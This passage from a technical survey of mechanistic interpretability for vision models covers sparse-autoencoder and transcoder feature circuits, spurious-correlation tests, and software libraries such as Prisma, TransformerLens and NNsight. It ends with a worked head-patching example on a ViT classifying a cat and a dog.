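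The channels on which the method abstains may matter to the model too. For digital watches, these channels responded mostly to hands and wrists. If ResNet-101 uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit that omits these channels looks cleaner but explains less of the model's behaviour. On ViT-B/16, certification changed the best accuracy by only about two percentage points, so most of the evidence for its benefits on images comes from ResNets.

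*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. It covers small changes to a fixed circuit's input. The proofs are hard to scale, and one of the paper's test networks has only 72 channels.

### Circuits of learned features

Pruning can separate two concepts in one channel, but the researcher must first notice that the channel has two. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of features and describes each activation x with a few of them:

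z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. x̂ is the reconstruction. If the training works, "terrier" and "metal cylinder" become separate features and can then serve as separate nodes in a circuit.

An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, so it doesn't show how a layer computed that activation. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. The direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is then easy to calculate, as *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows:

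edge strength = z_j × (d_j · e_i)

Here z_j is the earlier feature's activation, d_j is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and e_i is the direction the later feature reads. Only z_j changes from image to image. The calculation assumes the same features stay among the 1,024 that TopK selects. To include routes through attention, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt, which makes the model linear around that prompt.

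Transcoders seem to reconstruct activations at least as accurately as SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], and transcoders matched or slightly outperformed SAEs in all six settings when both used the same number of active features.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, built circuits from SAE features in a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and averaged each feature over all the tokens. Their search chooses the k features in the last layer that matter most for the class. It then works backwards, choosing the features with the strongest edges to those it has already selected. The strength of an edge from u to d is

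I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u − u₀)

where m is the class's logit minus the average logit, and u₀ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. They also corrected the gradients with LibraGrad. The table shows faithfulness in per cent, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Chosen features, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
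| Chosen features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Chosen neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Features therefore made much better nodes than neurons did, and the gradient correction made a large difference. A second test removes the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. It is less informative because random feature circuits scored 78% to 90%, while the chosen ones scored over 99%.

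The circuits can be easy to follow. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the strongest features in the first six layers responded to green. Features for round shapes appeared next, then features for round fruits, and finally a feature that responded only to Granny Smiths. Some early features depend on how the image is divided into patches. One detects L-shaped corners only when the whole corner falls within a single patch.

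### A test on spurious correlations

Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars include graffiti, and a classifier may learn to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. Kim and colleagues tested whether their circuits could reveal such associations in seven classes where earlier research had found them. For each class, they made a circuit from one photograph, keeping three features per layer. In the freight-car circuit, the final "freight car" feature drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

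They then removed the misleading feature and measured how well the model's scores separated images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue. On this measure, 1 means perfect separation.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

SpuFix is an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class. Removing one feature achieved about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement with almost no loss of accuracy, so removing a feature found in one photograph helped with others too. But the researchers already knew that these classes had a problem, and a person had to identify the misleading feature in the diagram. The test shows that a circuit can help locate and fix a known problem, which is easier than discovering an unsuspected one.

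### How many features an image needs

Feature circuits are practical only if a small number of features is active at a time. Joseph and colleagues found that SAEs for CLIP-B/32 used more than 500 features per patch token, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small at a similar quality of reconstruction. They suggest four explanations:

- Images may contain more information than text, and it may be less concentrated in a few common patterns.
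- CLIP-B/32 divides an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 can use 1,024, so each image token may have to carry more.
- The CLS token and the patch tokens do different jobs and may need different numbers of features at different depths.
- The training methods come from language models and may not suit images.

The second explanation can make the numbers match, since 500 divided by 20 is 25. But it assumes that a whole image and a full page of text contain similar amounts of information, which nobody has established.

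Training settings also matter, since an SAE trained to describe an image with fewer features will omit more. Most of the SAEs for patch tokens used a very weak penalty on active features, but one in the second-to-last layer had a much stronger penalty. It used only 89 features per token and explained 72% of the variation in the activations, while the SAE one layer earlier used 855 and explained 99%.

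Surprisingly, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions sometimes reduced the model's loss. In CLIP, this happened when SAEs with 64 active features reconstructed the CLS token in the last five layers, with the largest drop from 6.7622 to 6.7578. In DINO, it happened in five of the 12 layers, with the largest drop from 1.885 to 1.869. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise. The differences are small, and those in CLIP are particularly hard to interpret because its loss was close to that of random guessing. Even a real improvement would be a reason for caution in circuit research, because it would mean the reconstruction isn't an exact copy of what the model computes.

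Dense features make circuits grow quickly. With 500 active features at each of 50 tokens in 12 layers, one image produces 300,000 possible nodes. A 15-token sentence in GPT-2 Small, with 50 active features per token in each layer, produces 9,000. The number of possible edges grows faster still, because each edge connects a pair of features. With ten times as many features in each layer, a single token has 100 times as many possible edges between neighbouring layers, or 250,000 instead of 2,500. Attention between tokens adds more.

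Kim and colleagues kept their diagrams readable by averaging over tokens and drawing three features per layer, or 36 in a 12-layer model. The averaging removes information about where in the image each feature was active. Their faithfulness scores are averages over many circuit sizes, so the 94.1% for ViT doesn't mean that a diagram with three features per layer reproduces 94.1% of the model's behaviour.

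## Software for intervening on vision models

Vision models usually come as code that takes in pixels and returns class scores or an image vector. Patching, ablation and circuit searches require access to the values computed in between, so researchers use libraries that expose them. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created in 2022, is the usual choice for language models, and Prisma adapts its design to vision transformers. NNsight and PyTorch's built-in hooks work on almost any network but require more work from the researcher.

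### What the library has to do

A library for these experiments has four jobs:

- It gives equivalent activations the same name in every model. Otherwise the researcher has to rewrite each experiment for each model, because one developer may store the layers under `transformer.h` and another under `model.layers`.
- It caches activations, meaning that it saves them during a run for later use.
- It lets the researcher attach a function, called a hook, to a named activation. The hook receives the activation during the run, and the model continues with whatever the hook returns.
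- It leaves the output unchanged when no hook edits anything.

Caching every activation can take a lot of memory. In ViT-B/16, each layer has 12 × 197 × 197 attention weights per image, or about 466,000. For 128 photographs and 12 layers, the attention weights alone take 2.9 GB at four bytes each, so it's better to save only what the experiment needs.

Early versions of TransformerLens copied each model's weights into the library's own transformer code. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this made new architectures slow to add, and that any difference from the original code could cause bugs. Since version 3.0, released in April 2026, the library has instead kept the original model from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and wrapped it in an adapter. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* describes the adapter as a class that maps the model's component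 names to the library's.

The older TransformerLens loader processed a model's weights in two ways that changed the activations a researcher would save or patch, but not the predicted probabilities. It merged the learned scale of each normalisation step into the next layer's weights, and it centred the weights that write to the residual stream. The new version keeps the raw weights by default. Its migration guide advises turning the processing back on for analyses that depend on it, such as direct logit attribution.

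Small differences from the original model's output are normal. The fastest attention code never stores the attention weights, so a library that exposes them has to use slower code that rounds differently. Larger differences can reveal a bug. In 2026, TransformerLens's developers found that its wrappers stayed in training mode even when the model was making predictions. Some models therefore kept applying dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, and could give different outputs for the same input.

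### What images add

Pixel values must be on the same scale as those used to train the image model. For many ViTs, preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from each colour value and divides by 0.5, so white becomes 1. For many convolutional networks, it uses the ImageNet mean and standard deviation instead, so the red value of white becomes (1 − 0.485)/0.229 = 2.25. Using the wrong scale makes predictions worse without causing an error message. Standard preprocessing also often crops the photograph to its centre, which can cut off the object the researcher wants to study.

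Position numbers are also easy to get wrong. In a standard ViT, position 0 is the CLS token, but SigLIP has no CLS token, so its position 0 is the top-left image patch. DINOv2 with registers places four registers between the CLS token and the patch tokens. The location of a patch position also depends on the grid size. In a standard ViT, position 25 is the centre of a 7 by 7 grid, but in a 14 by 14 grid it is in the second row, towards the right.

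It also helps to check which activations the output depends on. LLaVA-1.5 takes its image tokens from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder and discards the CLS token. Patching the encoder's last layer therefore can't change LLaVA's answer, however important that layer is when CLIP is used alone.

Video transformers often cut a clip into tubelets, blocks that cover the same square in several consecutive frames. With tubelets of 2 frames by 16 by 16 pixels, a 32-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 tokens. Patching each token separately at every layer of a 12-layer model takes over 37,000 runs, and the results still can't separate the effects of the two frames inside a tubelet.

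Convolutional networks fit poorly into a transformer library because they have no tokens or heads to select. PyTorch's standard ResNet code also reuses one ReLU module within a block, so a hook on that module runs several times per image. The ReLU overwrites its input with its result, which can alter an activation that the researcher saved without copying.

### Prisma

Prisma's central class, HookedViT, is a vision counterpart of the older TransformerLens model class. Like that class, it copies a model's weights into its own transformer code. It also lets researchers save and edit activations without handling PyTorch's hooks directly. When Joseph announced the library in March 2024, it supported standard ViTs from timm (a popular collection of image models), TinyCLIP, a video transformer and some toy models. By 2025, it supported more than 75 image and video transformers.

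A library may load a model that some of its methods don't work on. In an early roadmap for Prisma, the developers marked support for the video transformer as done but listed two tasks as unfinished: testing interpretability methods on that model and writing full unit tests.

Prisma includes code for training SAEs and transcoders and more than 80 sets of trained weights, so researchers can study features in CLIP and DINO without first training their own. The weights include those for the dense SAEs that make feature circuits so large. Prisma also connects to ACDC, and researchers have used Prisma to adapt EAP to vision transformers.

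The nine toy transformers are useful for testing a method before applying it to a larger model. Eight have one to four layers, with an attention-only version and a version with MLPs at each depth. The ninth has three layers and 32-pixel image patches. Joseph included it because its 50 by 50 attention maps are small enough to explore in a web browser.

Joseph used Prisma's attention viewer to look at a ViT's first layer and found strongly geometric patterns. Joseph named a "corner head", an "edges head" and a "modulus head", and was struck that the model had learned about rows and columns from a flattened list of squares. But these names come from a first look at attention maps. Ablating the heads would show whether the model's predictions depend on them.

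It's unclear how actively anyone was maintaining Prisma by late 2026. In April 2025, Safety CLI's security listing for the package, *Vit-prisma*, gave version 0.1.4 from March 2024 as the latest packaged release. That release is over a year older than the 2025 paper on Prisma, so it may not include everything in the paper. It's safer to install Prisma from its code repository and record the exact version.

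### TransformerLens, NNsight, PyTorch hooks and Captum

TransformerLens is larger and under active development. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, but in June 2026 the developers still described TransformerLens as a library for language models. Its image support began with vision-language models. In May 2026, the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures` package included three adapters for versions of LLaVA and one for multimodal Gemma 3, but none for a standalone ViT, CLIP or DINO. The developers have since tested a few standalone ViTs.

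For the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.clip_vision_encoder* module provides names for the embedded image, the encoder's output, and the inputs and outputs of each layer's attention and MLP. These names cover the attention block as a whole, so patching a single head takes extra work. Some of the library's automatic tests skip the image encoder because the test inputs are shaped like text, so a vision-language model can pass them even if nobody has checked the hooks on its image side.

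Researchers who need another model can write their own adapter. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how to add one without changing the library.

NNsight is more general and, by its own description, can wrap any PyTorch module, including convolutional networks. Researchers write interventions as ordinary Python inside a `with` block, using the model's original component names. They can also skip a component, make an edit permanent, or access a step inside a component's code, which is useful for values that no component outputs separately. NNsight has a dedicated mode for diffusion models.

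The underlying design, called the intervention graph in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al.), separates the description of an experiment from the machine that runs the model. Researchers can therefore send an experiment to NDIF, a remote service, when a model is too large for their own hardware. This is most useful for large vision-language models, since a Base-size ViT runs on an ordinary computer.

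PyTorch hooks need no extra library. A forward hook receives a component's output and can return a replacement. The main limitation is that hooks attach only to components the original developer defined as separate modules. To patch one attention head in a typical ViT, the researcher can hook the input of the attention block's output projection, which holds all the heads' results side by side. If each head has 64 numbers, head 4 occupies entries 256 to 319, counting both heads and entries from zero.

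Captum is a PyTorch library for attribution that includes integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion. It can score an internal layer as well as the pixels, and it can replace parts of a layer's activation with a baseline, but it isn't designed for copying activations between runs. Its ordinary gradient methods have the same problems with attention and normalisation that LibraGrad was designed to correct.

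| | Prisma | TransformerLens 3 | NNsight | PyTorch hooks | Captum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone ViTs | Yes | A few | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that answer questions about images | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with extra code |
| Convolutional networks | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same names across models | Yes | Yes | Not by default | No | No |
| Saves activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | With extra code | One layer at a time |
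| Copies activations between runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | With extra code | No |
| Ready-made attribution maps | Logit attribution | Logit attribution | No | No | Yes |
| Trained vision SAEs | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Prisma probably takes the least work for a standard ViT or CLIP model, if its version of the model matches the original. TransformerLens makes more sense for a vision-language model it already supports, and NNsight for a convolutional network or an unusual design.

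### The cat–dog switch from start to finish

Joseph's switch from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" comes from Prisma's main demonstration, which uses a photograph of both animals. Joseph changed head 4 in layer 11 at the CLS token. Prisma's numbering starts at zero, so in a 12-layer ViT this is the fifth head of the last layer.

The intervention changes part of an activation called z, the weighted mixture of information that each head gathers for each token, before the output projection adds it to the residual stream. In a Base-size model with 32-pixel image patches, one layer's z holds 50 tokens × 12 heads × 64 numbers. The intervention overwrites the 64 numbers for one head at one token, or 1/600 of the total. Joseph reports that this head collects information from the cat's ears and face.

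Joseph describes the intervention both as activation patching and as a "minimum ablation", and doesn't specify the replacement value in the post. A version that takes it from a second photograph would work like this:

1. Choose a source photograph that shows only a Border collie, and prepare both photographs with the model's own preprocessing.
2. Run the model on the photograph with both animals and record the scores for "tabby" and "Border collie", which are ImageNet classes 281 and 232.
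3. Run the model on the source photograph and save its activations.
4. Run the model on the first photograph again, with a hook that overwrites head 4's z at the CLS token.
5. Compare the two scores with those from step 2.

In Prisma, steps 3 to 5 take only a few lines:

```python
name = "blocks.11.attn.hook_z"
_, source = model.run_with_cache(collie_image)

def patch(z, hook):
    z[:, 0, 4, :] = source[name][:, 0, 4, :]
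    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(both_image, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
difference = logits[0, 281] - logits[0, 232]
```

The two photographs don't need the same layout, because the CLS token is always at position 0 in this model. The patch is in the last layer, so the patched value can affect the answer only through that layer's MLP and the final steps before the classifier. The experiment can show that evidence about the cat reaches the CLS token through this head, but not where the model recognised the cat.

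A switched answer also doesn't show how large the effect is. If the scores were 10.1 for "tabby" and 10.0 for "Border collie", a shift of just over 0.1 would switch the answer. Scores could plausibly be this close for a photograph that contains both animals, and Joseph gives no scores in the post.

Several checks would make the result more convincing:

- Compare the model with the original. The photograph should get the same scores from HookedViT and the timm model, apart from rounding. Copying the photograph's own z back into the same run should change nothing.
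- Try other photographs. Joseph nicknamed this the "Cat-Dog Decider Head" but left open whether it does the same for other images with both animals. Photographs of a horse and a zebra would test whether it is specific to cats and dogs.
- Try other heads. If many randomly chosen heads also switch the answer, the two classes were probably almost tied. Testing all 144 heads on 100 photographs takes 14,400 patched runs. A head chosen because it worked on one photograph needs testing on new ones.
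- Patch in both directions. With separate photographs of a cat and a dog, the researcher can copy the head's z from each into the other. Backup heads could hide the effect in one direction.
- Try other replacement values. If the head's average z also switches the answer, removing the evidence for the cat is enough, and the head need not carry any evidence for the dog. Recording the "tabby" and "Border collie" scores separately helps here too.
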